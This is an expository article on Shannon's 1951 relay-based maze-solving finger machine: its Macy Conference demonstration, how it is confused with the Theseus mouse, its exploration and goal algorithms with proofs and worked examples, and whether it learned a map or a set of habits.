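# Shannon's maze-solving machine and the early arguments over whether machines learn and pursue goals

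## The 1951 demonstration and its setting

Claude Shannon's maze-solving machine was an electromechanical device that found a route through a maze by trial and error and then followed that route without a mistake. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories and the founder of information theory, presented it in New York in March 1951, at the Eighth Macy Conference on Cybernetics. People have cited it ever since in arguments over whether machines can learn or pursue goals. Those arguments depend on small facts about the machine, and later accounts get several of them wrong, including what it looked like.

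The audience saw a maze of five by five squares with a metal "sensing finger" on a carriage above it. One motor drove the finger east and west, and another drove it north and south. Shannon chose a goal by pinning a round metal contact into a socket at the centre of a square. Each time the finger hit a barrier, it went back to the middle of its square and tried another side, until it touched the contact. This closed a circuit that lit a lamp beside the finger, rang a bell and stopped the motors. On a second run, the finger reached the goal without hitting anything.

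Shannon could put a barrier between any two neighbouring squares. A five-by-five grid has 40 such places, so there were 2⁴⁰ possible arrangements, or just over a trillion, though some walled off the goal. Nobody could have wired in a route for each one beforehand. The finger went straight to the goal on the second run using information the circuit had stored during the first. Shannon also showed that when he moved the barriers and the old route stopped working, the finger began to search again after a while.

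### The meeting

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a charity for medical research, sponsored ten of these meetings between 1946 and 1953. They dealt with ideas about control and communication in animals, machines and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named this subject "cybernetics" in a 1948 book, and the meetings adopted the name a year later. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, they did so because Heinz von Foerster, whom the group had just made editor of its proceedings, found the existing title too long to manage with his limited English.

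The eighth meeting took place on 15 and 16 March 1951. Wiener and John von Neumann, whom people now associate most closely with cybernetics, had stopped coming. Shannon attended as a guest, and had spoken the year before about redundancy in printed English. In *The Macy Conferences*, an essay against the legends about the series, Whitaker (2003) notes that he attended only three of the ten meetings and did less than others to spread information theory there.

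Ten other people spoke in the session on the machine, and the American Society for Cybernetics' *Coalescence of Cybernetics* lists their fields. Leonard Savage and Walter Pitts were mathematicians, Savage chiefly a statistician. Julian Bigelow and von Foerster were electrical engineers. Ralph Gerard studied the physiology of nerves, and Warren McCulloch, who chaired the series, was a neuropsychiatrist. Henry Brosin was a psychiatrist and Hans-Lukas Teuber a psychologist. Margaret Mead was an anthropologist, and Lawrence Frank came from social science. Perhaps four of the ten could have followed a relay diagram easily, and most of the others had spent their careers studying people or brains.

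The mix mattered because the group had long argued over mental vocabulary. Year after year, mathematicians and engineers complained that the psychiatrists explained things with words nobody could define. At this same meeting, Herbert Birch, who studied animal communication, distinguished mere interaction from "true communication", which in his view involved anticipation and intention. Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth attacked the distinction as ambiguous and mentalist, according to the American Society for Cybernetics. Shannon's machine also prompted plenty of loose talk about minds, but hardly anyone objected.

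### Two machines

Most retellings of the 1951 meeting describe the wrong machine. *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of a Shannon biography, says the participants discussed Theseus, a wooden mouse with copper whiskers that looked for a metal cheese. In Limn's *Running Amok in Labyrinthine Systems*, the historian Rebecca Lemov writes that Shannon unveiled an "electronic rat" named Rat, though she goes on to mention a sensing finger and two motors.

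Shannon built two maze solvers. Sugimoto (2010), in *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine*, distinguishes the two, drawing on Shannon's papers at the Library of Congress and the telephone company's files. The finger machine came first and was the one shown at the Macy meeting. For the mouse, Shannon seems to have kept the main circuits and rebuilt the parts above them. The moving carriage went under a metal floor and carried an electromagnet in place of the finger's sensing parts. The electromagnet pulled a small wooden mouse, which had three wheels and a permanent magnet inside, across the floor. When the mouse's copper whiskers touched an aluminium wall, current flowed and the circuit registered a barrier.

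Shannon's finger machine is easily confused with his mouse. His typescript on the finger machine is titled "Theseus", and the conference volume's editors wrote of Shannon's "innocent rat". The mouse is at the MIT Museum, but nobody knows where the finger machine is. The first full history of the meetings, Steve Joshua Heims's *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), is about the social scientists and psychiatrists, and Heims warned readers not to use it for technical details.

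Confusing the two machines has, however, led to wrong figures. *The Man-Machines* gives the mouse 75 relays (the electrical switches that controlled it), but it was the finger machine that had about 75. A July 1952 article in the journal *Electrical Engineering*, reprinted in cyberneticzoo's *1952 – “Theseus” Maze-Solving Mouse*, counts 90 in the mouse, 50 for memory and 40 for control, and a Bell company magazine put the final total near 100. Conversely, even Sugimoto credits the finger machine with running the maze in 12 to 15 seconds after learning it, a time she takes from *Life* magazine's article about the mouse.

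The date of the mouse is harder to settle. The main evidence is as follows.

| Date | Evidence | Which machine |
|---|---|---|
| Undated; about 1950 in Sugimoto's estimate | Shannon's typescript "Theseus" | Finger; a magnetic mouse appears as an idea |
| 4 March 1951 | Memorandum by Hendrik Bode, director of mathematics at Bell Labs | A maze solver that Shannon had lately built; type not stated |
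| 15–16 March 1951 | Macy presentation | Finger |
| March 1952 | *Popular Science* | Mouse |
| May and July 1952 | *Time* and *Life* | Mouse |
| 1952 | Bell Labs film with Shannon | Mouse |
| 1975 | Bell Labs' official history | Mouse, dated to 1952 |
| Recent | MIT Museum label | Mouse, dated to 1950 |

The museum date of 1950 for the mouse has spread widely, appearing in MIT News' *Shannon collection shows wit and whimsy* and the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Replica of Theseus*. MIT Technology Review's *Mighty mouse* reports that Shannon built the mouse at home in 1950 and that the 1952 film shows one of several later versions from Bell Labs. That could be right, and Sugimoto, citing a letter Shannon wrote in 1982, also places both machines around 1950. But a letter written thirty years after the event is weak evidence for a difference of a year or so, and Sugimoto cites no document from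 before 1952 that describes a working mouse. The typescript, which she dates to about 1950, presents the mouse as something one might build.

It is also unclear why Shannon would have taken the finger machine to New York if he had a mouse running at home, though the finger machine may have been easier to carry. Most likely, the 1950 date belongs to the finger machine and was later attached to the better-known mouse. cyberneticzoo's *1950 – Maze-Solving Mouse* shows how that can happen. Its author believes that Shannon built the first version, the machine in the Macy paper, in 1950, but files it under "mouse" and gives the paper's title as "Presentation of a Maze-Solving Mouse", where Shannon wrote "Machine". The mouse must have been running by the winter of 1951–52, in time to appear in a magazine that March, and probably did not exist when the Macy group met.

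### Relays and feedback

A relay is an electrically operated switch. Current through a coil makes it a magnet, and the magnet pulls a small metal arm that opens or closes contacts in another circuit. Telephone exchanges used relays in huge numbers to connect calls. Two properties made them useful for a maze. A relay is either operated or released, so it can store one binary digit. An engineer can also route a relay's holding current through its own contacts, so that it stays operated after the original signal has gone. At the level of the parts, "memory" means only this ability to store a digit and hold it. Two relays together have four possible states, enough to store one of the four compass directions, and Shannon gave each of the maze's twenty-five squares a pair.

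Feedback, the idea behind the conference series, occurs when the results of a system's action return to it as input. The usual example is a thermostat, which turns on a heater when the room cools and turns it off once the heater has warmed the room. This is negative feedback, because the returning signal reduces the deviation from a set value. In positive feedback, the returning signal increases the deviation, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

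The finger machine had feedback in the broad sense, because hitting a barrier changed the finger's next movement. It differed from a thermostat, though, which responds to the gap between the actual temperature and the set one. Shannon's circuit registered when the finger hit a barrier or reached the goal, but it did not measure how far the finger was from the goal.

### Rats, and earlier machines

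Shannon's choice of a maze meant something particular to this audience, because psychologists had studied learning by putting rats in mazes for half a century. Willard Small began the practice at Clark University around 1900, with a layout adapted from the hedge maze at Hampton Court in England. (*The Man-Machines* repeats a report that Shannon got the idea for the mouse after taking twenty minutes to escape from the same hedges.) Psychologists put a hungry rat at the entrance and food at the end, counted wrong turnings on each run, and treated the falling count as a measure of learning.

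Psychologists disagreed about what a rat learned in a maze. Clark Hull, at Yale, held that it learned a chain of responses. The sight and feel of one junction set off a turn, the turn brought the rat to the next junction, and so on to the food. Reward strengthened each link, especially those nearest the end. Hull's theory explained the rat's behavior through habits and the conditions that strengthened them, without assuming that the rat had an inner picture of the maze. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, held that rats learn the layout of the place. In a 1948 paper, he called this knowledge a cognitive map.

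Tolman's best evidence came from an experiment with Charles Honzik in 1930. Some rats found food at the end of the maze every day. Others wandered the same maze for ten days without food there and made many errors. When food appeared on the eleventh day, the second group's errors fell almost at once to the level of the first. If reward builds the habit, these rats should have needed many rewarded runs to catch up. They behaved as though they already knew the maze and now had a reason to use it. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues blocked a roundabout path that rats had learned and offered new ones leading in different directions. The path that the most rats chose pointed close to where the food had been.

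Hull's side pointed out that a lamp had stood near the food in the 1946 experiment, so the rats might simply have headed for the light. To explain the sudden improvement, Hull came to treat the amount of reward as affecting how vigorously an animal uses a habit, separately from how strong the habit is. The argument was still going in 1951.

Shannon's machine showed that a device with no picture of the maze can produce the pattern that psychologists measured, with many errors on the first run and none on the second. The conference volume's editors thought the machine rather unlike a real rat, but found its mechanics "strikingly similar to the notions held by certain learning theorists" about rats. The machine only partly fits Hull's theory. In Hull's chain, each response depends on the one before it, but Shannon's machine attached a direction to each square, so the finger could start from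 the middle of a route it had learned and still finish. It could not choose an untried path because it led in the right direction, as Tolman claimed his rats could. The machine's performance doesn't settle what rats do, since two very different mechanisms can produce the same drop in errors.

Shannon was also not the first to build a machine for this purpose. Thomas Ross described one in "Machines That Think", published in *Scientific American* in 1933. Its feeler tracked the slots of a comb-shaped maze, and on a later run the machine skipped the dead ends. Two years later Ross and the psychologist Stevenson Smith exhibited a wheeled "robot rat" at the University of Washington. Ross wanted to test theories of learning by building them, which is close to what the Macy editors saw in Shannon's device. In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built SNARC, a network of 40 artificial neurons that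 simulated a rat in a maze by adjusting the strength of its connections. MIT News calls Shannon's mouse "the first learning device of its kind", and the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum calls it the "very first self-learning machine". Ross's machine preceded it by almost twenty years, so the second claim is wrong, and the first is true only if "of its kind" is read narrowly.

### The printed record

Almost everything known about the audience's reaction comes from one text, the conference volume published in 1952. Umpleby (2008) notes in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* that only the last five of the group's ten meetings have written proceedings.

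The text is an edited document, though it is laid out like a play script, with names and lines, and readers may take it as what people actually said. Sugimoto describes it as a rough record of the talk and the questions. Von Foerster edited the series with Mead and Teuber as assistants, and all three had spoken in the session on the machine, so they were editing their own remarks as well as everyone else's. They also had views on what deserved printing. After the tenth meeting, Teuber threatened to resign if the discussion was published at all, and the final volume contains only papers.

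This matters little for the wording of the technical exchanges, since Shannon's answers agree with the typescript on how the machine worked. It matters more for tone, because many remarks in the 1951 discussion could be read as either jokes or serious claims. It also makes it harder to draw conclusions from what the printed session leaves out. The session consists mostly of questions about the circuit, interspersed with jokes in psychological language, and contains almost no open disagreement about whether the machine learned anything. Perhaps nobody raised the matter, or perhaps the editors trimmed it. The explicit dispute on record came the following March, when Bigelow and Pitts pressed the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby to explain in what sense a quite different machine could learn.

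## How the machine solved a maze

According to Sugimoto, Hendrik Bode pointed out in a memorandum of March 1951 that a few rules about how the finger leaves each square completely determined the machine's behaviour. Anyone can work through these rules with pencil and paper. If the maze doesn't change, they guarantee that the finger finds the goal whenever an open path exists, and that the directions stored along the way lead back to the goal.

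### The hardware

The partitions were wires, and the operator had to leave every square at least one open side. The finger moved along a lead screw, a long threaded rod that lay north to south on the finger's carriage. When the finger touched a wire, it closed a circuit and the machine registered a barrier. The machine could not sense a barrier from a distance, so it could test a side only by driving the finger at it.

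The machine had about 75 relays, and 50 of them formed its memory. Each square had a pair of relays that stored its remembered direction, which is the compass direction in which the finger had last left that square. The other 25 or so relays handled the current run. Some recorded the side from which the finger had entered its current square, and others recorded the direction it was heading. In *Computers and Automata* (1953), Shannon put the mouse's total at about 110 relays, a little above the other published counts.

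### The two strategies

The machine had two modes of operation. In the exploration strategy, it did the following whenever the finger entered a square:

1. Read the remembered direction and turn 90 degrees anticlockwise from it.
2. If the finger has just come in by that side, skip it and turn another 90 degrees.
3. Otherwise, drive the finger that way. If it strikes a barrier, bring it back to the centre, turn another 90 degrees and try again.
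4. If a full turn has produced no way out, go round once more, this time without skipping the side of entry.
5. On leaving, store the new direction in place of the old one.

In Sugimoto's example, the finger last left a square by the east and now enters it from the south. It tries north, and if it hits a barrier there it tries west. If west is closed too, it skips south and goes east. If someone has blocked the east side in the meantime, it tries north and west again and then goes back out by the south.

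Shannon added the skip during development. Before that, the finger often turned back the way it had come and went over the whole maze again, and solving took about three times as long.

When the finger touched the goal contact, a relay switched the machine to the goal strategy. From then on, the finger first tried the remembered direction in each square. If it met a barrier, it turned 90 degrees anticlockwise and tried again, and the exit it found replaced the old one in memory. The exploration strategy differed mainly in starting 90 degrees further round from the remembered direction.

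The machine also had a move counter, which returned it to exploration if it made 24 moves under the goal strategy without reaching the goal. Shannon called this the "discouragement circuit" in his typescript, and he jokingly described it as antineurotic.

The finger usually took between 100 and 200 moves from square to square to find the goal. It took fewer than 1,000 even with the hardest maze, the worst starting square and the worst initial contents of the memory. The published times are for the mouse. The Bell text reprinted in cyberneticzoo's *“Theseus” Maze-Solving Mouse* gives a minute or two for the first run and 12 to 15 seconds for the second.

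### A small maze, move by move

In a simple example, squares S, J and G lie in a row from west to east, with the start at S and the goal at G. A fourth square, B, is a blind alley north of J. Partitions or the edge of the board block all the other sides. Before the run, the relays happen to hold north for S, east for J and north for B.

| Move | Finger in | Came from | Remembered direction | What happens | New direction stored |
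|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | (start) | north | strikes west and south, leaves east | S: east |
| 2 | J | west | east | leaves north | J: north |
| 3 | B | south | north | strikes west, skips south, strikes east, north and west again, leaves south | B: south |
| 4 | J | north | north | leaves west | J: west |
| 5 | S | east | east | strikes north, west and south, skips east, strikes the same three again, leaves east | S: east |
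| 6 | J | west | west | strikes south, leaves east | J: east |

The finger has moved through S, J, B, J, S, J and G, making six moves and striking barriers 13 times. The memory now holds east for S, east for J and south for B. If the operator puts the finger back at S, the goal strategy takes it east to J and east to G, in two moves, without striking a barrier. It skips the blind alley because J's relays no longer hold north.

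Before the run began, the relays for square J already stored the correct direction, east. The exploration strategy turned the finger away from east because it always starts a quarter turn past the stored direction. The machine had no way to check whether an old direction was still useful.

The skip rule didn't help in this maze. Without it, the finger would have made the same six moves and struck only seven barriers, because the only way out of a blind alley is the side of entry, and the rule delays trying that side. The rule helps in corridors, where each square has two open sides, by making the finger leave through the side it didn't enter. Without the rule, the finger may turn back partway along a corridor, depending on the direction its relays happen to hold.

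### Why exploration reaches the goal

The finger always reaches G if an open path exists. This isn't obvious, because the finger returned to its starting square in the example, and in a larger maze one might expect it to settle into a loop that never touches the goal.

Suppose the finger explored for ever without finding the goal. The board has only 25 squares, so the finger would return to at least one of them infinitely often. On each visit to that square, it starts a quarter turn past its last exit, so over many visits it repeatedly comes to each of the four sides. When it comes to an open side, it either leaves through it into the neighbouring square or skips it, having just arrived from that square. Either way, it has visited the neighbour, so it must visit the neighbour infinitely often too.

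The same argument applies to the neighbour's neighbours, and so on through every opening until it covers all the squares the finger can get to. The goal is one of these, so the finger must have reached it, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument holds whatever the relays stored at the start. Even if the operator changed the maze completely and left the old directions in the memory, the search would still succeed, though it might take longer.

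### Why the remembered directions lead to the goal

The second guarantee is that, after exploration, the directions the machine remembers for the squares its finger has visited contain no loop. Each direction points from one square to the next, so if the directions in four squares formed a loop, a finger following them would go round forever.

The arrow in each square that the finger has left points to the square it entered when it last left. The finger is either in that second square now or last left it after it last left the first. Following the arrows therefore leads to squares with later and later last departures, until the path reaches the finger's present position. The arrows cannot form a loop, because the last departure from any square in the loop would have to be later than itself.

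Once the finger reaches the goal, a chain of arrows leads there from every visited square. The operator can then put the finger down in any of those squares, and it will follow the arrows to the goal.

The example shows why the proof has to stop at the finger's current square. After the third move, the finger is back in J. The arrow in B points south to J, and the arrow in J, which dates from the second move, still points north to B, so the two arrows form a ring. The ring disappears when the finger leaves J heading west and the new direction replaces the old one.

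This proof does not use the turning rule. Storing the last exit from each square would keep the trail free of rings even if the finger wandered at random. The turning rule ensures only that the finger reaches the goal. Florescu, Levine and Peres (2014) use the same fact about last exits in *The range of a rotor walk* to work out how much ground a walker with a similar rule covers on networks of any size.

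### The route need not be short

The rules don't guarantee that each square's memory held the direction of the shortest way to the goal, as Sugimoto writes it did. Suppose a block of two by two squares has no partitions inside it, with the start S in the southwest corner, P in the southeast, Q in the northeast and the goal in the northwest. If the relays hold north for S, east for P and north for Q, the finger in S turns from north to west and hits a barrier, turns south and hits another, then turns east and leaves. In P it goes north, and in Q it goes west to the goal, which is directly north of S.

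The finger has made three moves where one would have done. On the next run it makes the same three, because the direction stored for S is now east, and east is open. Under the goal strategy, it will never try the north side of S. The machine kept the first route that worked, without the detours that led back to a square already on it. In mazes where only one route joins any two squares, the first route is also the shortest.

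A simpler method, often suggested, is to keep one hand on a wall while walking through the maze. This needs no memory in the squares, and it works where every wall connects with the outer one. It can fail where the passages form closed loops. On Shannon's board, the operator could leave the 16 outer squares as an open corridor, wall off the nine inner squares except for one gap, and put the goal in the middle. A finger that followed the outer wall would circle the corridor forever, passing the gap each time. Under the exploration strategy, the finger would visit the square beside the gap repeatedly and eventually try the open side.

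### A loop after the partitions move

Both guarantees assume that the partitions don't move. If the operator moves even one after the machine has learned a route, the goal strategy can send the finger round in a circle.

Another block of four squares has A in the southwest, B in the southeast, C in the northeast and D in the northwest. A partition separates A from D. The finger has learned a route from A east to B, north to C, west to D, and then west again out of the block towards the goal. The operator now moves the partition from between A and D to the west side of D. The finger can still reach the goal by a longer route through the east side of B.

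The finger starts in A and follows the old directions to B, C and D. There it tries west and strikes the new barrier. It turns 90 degrees anticlockwise, finds the south side open, and enters A. D's relays now hold south and A's still hold east, so the finger keeps repeating the same circuit without striking anything. It never tries the east side of B because it tries the north side first, and that side is always open.

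The proof about arrows explains the failure. As the finger moves, only the old arrow in its current square can complete a ring among the squares it has visited since the change. The finger follows that arrow under the goal strategy, but turns away from it under the exploration strategy and so can't get stuck in the ring. In the same block, an exploring finger that came into B from A would start from north, skip west, where it had entered, try south, and then leave by the east.

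Shannon used the counter to break this loop. After 24 moves, or six circuits of the four-square ring, the machine goes back to exploring and finds the way out through B. Shannon chose 24 to match the board. A route through 25 squares that enters none of them twice has at most 24 moves, so a finger still travelling after that cannot be on a good route.

The counter would also stop the finger from circling in a maze that nobody had changed. This use follows from the rules, although it doesn't appear in accounts of the machine. Squares that the finger has never visited keep whatever directions their relays held before, and those directions could form a ring. If the operator put the finger down in such a region under the goal strategy, it could circle there until the counter intervened.

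### Rotor-router walks

The rule that Shannon's relays were running by 1951 is almost the same as one mathematicians now study, called the rotor-router walk. Every point of a network has an arrow towards one of its neighbours. At each step, a walker turns the arrow at its present point to the next neighbour in a fixed order, then moves in the new direction. Bou-Rabee and Peres (2026), in *Eulerian walkers on ℤ² have range exponent 2/3*, trace the rule to two papers of 1996, one by physicists modelling systems that drift into a critical state without outside tuning and the other by computer scientists looking for a way to explore a territory. James Propp proposed it again around 2000 as a substitute for random walks and gave it its present name.

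Shannon's machine differed from a rotor-router walker in two respects. The first is that its finger could strike barriers, whereas a walker always has a neighbour to step to. This difference does not matter. Kim, Kong and Choi (2026), in *Autonomous Mobile Robots on a Computing Field*, consider a robot with no memory of its own on a floor whose cells each hold one of four directions. This is close to Shannon's arrangement, where the memory also belonged to the squares. When their robot tries to leave the floor, it stays where it is and the cell's direction moves on to the next. Deleting these failed attempts from the record leaves an ordinary rotor-router walk, and the same holds when Shannon's finger strikes a barrier.

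The second difference, the skip rule, does matter because it breaks the fixed order of exits. The theorems about rotor-router walks therefore apply to the machine as it was before Shannon added the skip.

Florescu and colleagues give a bound on how long such a walk can take to visit every square. The walker needs at most twice the number of open passages multiplied by the greatest distance between any two squares, where distance is the number of moves along the shortest open path.

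This follows from dividing the walk into laps, each of which ends when the walker has returned to its starting square as many times as that square has open sides. During a lap, the walker never crosses the same passage twice in the same direction. A square repeats an exit only after using all its others, so it would need one more visit than it has open sides. Until some passage repeats, though, each arrival must come through a different side, so a square can't have that many arrivals. The starting square is the exception because the walker's first visit there needed no arrival. The first repeated passage therefore leads out of the starting square, and by then the lap is over. So a lap can't have more moves than there are passages, counted in both directions. Florescu and colleagues also show that on each lap, the walker leaves every square visited on the previous lap by all of its open sides.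 The explored area therefore grows by at least one move in every open direction per lap, and after as many laps as the greatest distance, the walker has been everywhere.

With no partitions, Shannon's board has 40 passages, or 80 counting both directions, and the greatest distance is 8, from corner to opposite corner, so the bound is 80 times 8, or 640 moves. If the partitions turn the whole board into one winding corridor of 25 squares, there are 48 directed passages and the greatest distance is 24, so the bound is 48 times 24, or 1,152 moves. For any maze on the board, the bound is at most 80 times 24, or 1,920 moves.

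In the corridor, the worst case without the skip rule is a start at one end, a goal at the other, and a memory in which every square already points towards the goal. The finger turns away from each stored direction, so it goes back from every new square to the beginning of the corridor and then advances one square further than before. Reaching the second square takes 1 move in total, the third 4 and the fourth 9. The totals continue as square numbers, so reaching the 25th square takes 24², or 576 moves. With the skip rule, the finger can't reverse inside a corridor, so the same journey takes 24 moves.

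That is a far greater reduction than Shannon's factor of three. But most mazes mix corridors with blind alleys and junctions, where the skip helps less or not at all, so an average of about three is believable. Shannon's limit of 1,000 moves for the hardest case is harder to check, because it applies to the machine with the skip, for which these papers prove no bound, and Sugimoto does not explain where the figure comes from.

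The bounds can't be lowered much in general. Florescu and colleagues cite a result by Bampas and others that every network has some setting of the arrows and some order of turning at each point that make the walk take at least a quarter of the product. For the corridor, that is 288 moves, half of the true worst case.

For ordinary settings, Kim and colleagues' figures are closer to what Shannon saw. Their robot took 144 attempts, counting blocked ones, to visit all 24 cells of a six-by-four floor on which every cell initially pointed north. If nothing stops such a robot, it eventually settles into a fixed tour that crosses every passage once in each direction. On an open board of Shannon's size, the tour would take 100 attempts, of which 80 would be moves and 20 would be contacts with the outer wall.

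The machine's two relays per square were also the smallest memory that would work. According to *Time and space optimality of rotor-router graph exploration* (2015), a walker without memory of its own needs each point to have at least enough storage to tell its exits apart, which takes two binary digits for four exits. The paper also proves that on some networks, no rule for such walkers can explore faster than the rotor-router by more than a constant factor, however much storage the points have. Shannon's finger wasn't strictly a walker of this kind, since a few relays recorded the side by which it had entered a square, and the skip rule depended on that information.

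A search with more memory can be faster. In a method from 1882 by the French engineer Charles Trémaux, the walker marks each passage when using it, prefers unmarked passages, and never uses a passage more than twice. The search therefore takes at most 80 moves on Shannon's open board, and at most 48 in any maze where only one route joins each pair of squares. In the small example with the blind alley, Trémaux's method would take four moves, from S to J, to B, back to J and on to G. Shannon's machine took six because J's relays could record only the side by which the finger last left, not the other sides it had used.

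Relying on last exits takes many more moves as the board gets larger. In August 2026, Bou-Rabee and Peres proved a conjecture from 1996 about a board with no edges or partitions, on which the arrows start in random directions. After *t* moves, the explored region has a radius of order *t*^(1/3). The physicists who made the conjecture reasoned that, once the walk has settled down, the walker must leave every visited square about four times before the region grows by one square all round. A region of radius *r* contains on the order of *r*² squares, so each extra layer takes on the order of *r*² moves, and reaching radius *r* takes on the order of *r*³. Doubling the radius therefore takes about eight times as many moves. A walker that chose each direction at random would visit more squares in *t* moves, on the order of *t*/log *t* compared with *t*^(2/3) for the walker that follows the arrows.

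## What it remembered and what it forgot

"Memory" can mean a persisting state, a record of past events, a habit, or a map of a place. Shannon's machine clearly had a persisting state but kept almost no record of past events. It is harder to decide whether the machine had a map or only habits, partly because scholars disagree about what Tolman meant by a map.

### Fifty binary digits

To a telephone engineer, memory meant a stored state. Shannon wrote an unpublished paper in 1949 on how much memory a telephone exchange needs, and Sugimoto notes that Shannon stressed the memory circuit in his typescript on the finger machine. The 50 memory relays held 50 binary digits, so they had 2⁵⁰ possible settings, about a thousand for every possible maze.

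The machine worked the same whichever relays held the digits. The relays were not in the squares, and the finger's position determined which pair the control circuit used. An engineer could therefore move a square's memory to another pair by moving the connections and copying the setting, and the finger would travel as before. Exchanging two squares' settings without their connections would spoil the route. In the small maze with the blind alley, exchanging the settings of J and B would leave J with B's direction, south, and the finger would run into a barrier.

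### No record of the journey

Shannon described the remembered directions as a vector field over the maze. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point of a region, as a weather map does for wind.

The arrows preserve very little of what happened on the way to the goal. In the small maze, the finger entered J three times and struck barriers 13 times, but afterwards the relays held only east for S, east for J and south for B. A different run could leave the same settings. Suppose S's relays already held east and J's held south, and the operator started the finger in B. It would go south to J and then east to G, and the relays would end up with the same settings, though the finger had never been in S.

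The arrows preserve some of the order in which the finger last left the squares, which keeps them free of loops after a successful search. But S and B both point to J, and the relays don't show which of the two the finger left first. Outside this memory, the control circuit kept only the side by which the finger had entered its current square, the finger's current heading and, under the goal strategy, a count of moves.

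Bigelow asked whether the machine could go back from the goal to the start. Shannon answered that it could not, because the directions branch when followed backwards. Each square has only one arrow leading out but can have several leading in. In the small maze, the path back from G reaches J, where arrows arrive from both S and B, and nothing marks S as the start. Even in a corridor with no branches, the machine could not have retraced its route, because it used only the direction stored for the finger's current square, which led towards the goal.

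Shannon's typescript lists ideas that Bell Labs could try to patent. According to Sugimoto, one of them is a machine that can solve a maze and go back over its route. Shannon presumably meant repeating the route from the beginning, which his machine could do, so the typescript probably doesn't contradict his answer.

The operator could return the finger to the start by moving the goal contact there and letting the machine explore again, but the new directions would replace those to the old goal. Storing directions to every possible goal at once would have taken 25 sets of 50 relays, or 1,250 relays.

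McCulloch compared the machine to a man who knows a town but doesn't remember how he went. The machine indeed had no memory of its route, but "knows a town" overstates what it had learned. Someone who knows a town can get to the station or the town hall, while the machine could get to only one place. Its memory was more like signs to the station on every corner, which let a stranger reach the station from any street without learning where anything else is.

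### A map or a set of responses

The vector field can reasonably be called a map, because the finger could start from any square it had visited and the machine could add to what it had stored. In *Computers and Automata*, Shannon explained that the mouse, when put down in an unexplored part of the maze, blundered about until it reached a part it had explored and then went directly to the goal. The machine stored directions for the new squares along the way, so the operator could build up a complete set of directions for the board by starting the mouse in one unexplored part after another.

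Some of what Tolman wrote in 1948 also fits Shannon's machine. He described a map of "routes and paths and environmental relationships" that determines what the animal does, and he allowed for narrow "strip" maps that contain only one path to a goal. Shannon's arrows gave one path to the goal from each square.

The machine could imitate Tolman's result with delayed food, in which rats that had wandered a maze without reward improved almost at once when food appeared. Suppose the finger explores a board with no goal contact on it. The arrows in the squares it has visited always lead to its present position. If the operator puts the contact in that square, the machine switches to the goal strategy, and on the next run the finger goes straight there from any visited square. A machine without a map can therefore show a sudden drop in errors. But if the operator puts the contact anywhere else,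 the finger has to go on searching.

The argument against calling the field a map is based on what the relays left out. A plan of the partitions would need one binary digit for each of the 40 places where a barrier could stand and five more for the position of the goal, so it would have fitted into Shannon's 50 relays. (Marking which places the finger had not yet tested would have raised the total from 45 digits to about 69.) With a suitable circuit, a machine could use such a plan to work out a route from any square to any other. Shannon's machine did not store one. If the finger had visited every square, an engineer who read the relays could infer that 24 of the 40 places were open, but would learn nothing about the other 16, however often the finger had struck barriers there.

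Shannon's machine resembled the model of the brain that Tolman attributed to his opponents. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman’s Cognitive Maps*, quotes him as saying that they treated the brain as a telephone switchboard, with simple switches that joined each incoming signal to an outgoing one, whereas he thought it was more like a map control room. Shannon's machine used actual telephone relays to join each square to one movement, although the finger's travels changed the connections.

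An animal with a map should also be able to take a shortcut it has never used. The machine could not do this. Tolman believed his rats had done so in the 1946 experiment with the blocked path, but most later attempts to repeat the result have failed. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed a dozen replications with rats, squirrel monkeys and humans. Only 17% of the experiments showed shortcutting. In 32%, the subjects favoured paths next to the one they had learned, and in 26% they had no preference. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* describes one such test, in which people learned a virtual copy of the maze and then had 18 new routes to choose from.

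Choosing a path next to the blocked one is roughly what the finger of Shannon's machine did, which weakens this experiment as evidence that rats had something the machine lacked. The similarity doesn't show that rats store one direction per place, since an animal might choose a neighbouring path for many reasons.

Scholars also disagree about whether Tolman meant his maps to be inside the animal. On the usual reading, a cognitive map is stored information about the layout of a place. Delmore argues that Tolman meant it as a metaphor, and sometimes as an actual diagram, for the causes of behaviour, and points out that he hardly mentioned maps again in the remaining 12 years of his career. On Delmore's reading, Shannon's field is close to a map, because it is a diagram of what governs the finger's movements. But an observer can draw that diagram without supposing that the machine contains a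 picture of the maze. Delmore's reading fits awkwardly with one sentence, in which Tolman writes that something like a field map forms in the rat's brain.

On the usual reading, the vector field was a set of responses rather than a map. It held knowledge of what to do in each square to reach one particular goal. "Habit" is the nearest ordinary word, but these responses differed from the habits Hull described, because a single exit from a square fixed the direction and success did not strengthen it. The 50 memory relays did not change when the finger touched the goal contact.

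### Three ways of forgetting

Shannon listed forgetting among the machine's abilities, along with solving the maze and repeating the solution. "Forgetting" could refer to any of three events, which affected the relays quite differently.

Turning off the power released the relays and erased the whole solution at once. Each square's pair of relays had four settings, all of which stood for directions, so no setting could show that the finger had not visited the square. After a power cut, every square still held a direction, presumably the same one everywhere, and the control circuit treated it like any other.

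The machine overwrote its stored directions one at a time and kept no copy of the old ones. Shannon described this kind of forgetting in his 1953 account of how the mouse revised its memory after striking a new partition.

The move counter ended the goal strategy after 24 moves without success, but it left all 50 relays unchanged. The finger then turned away from the stored directions instead of following them, and they disappeared only as it passed through the squares again. If the operator could have switched the goal strategy back on immediately after the change, the finger would have followed its old directions again.

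Teuber asked whether the machine, once it had gone back to exploring, had to relearn the whole maze or could still use part of what it had stored. Shannon said the old information was actually doing harm. This was literally true, because when the machine explores, it tries the stored direction last, even if that direction is still the right one.

Square J in the small maze is an extreme case. Its relays could hold any of four directions. If they hold east, the correct one, a finger arriving from S goes into the blind alley, while any of the other three sends it to the goal on its next move. If the operator put the finger back at S after the first run and restored the exploration strategy, the finger would again need six moves and would strike barriers 16 times, three more than on the first run, even though the memory held a perfect route when it set out.

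Bigelow proposed revising the memory one square at a time. The machine already does this when the finger strikes a new barrier under the goal strategy. If the new exit soon rejoins the old route, most of the stored directions remain useful. The old information does harm only after the counter has switched the machine back to exploration.

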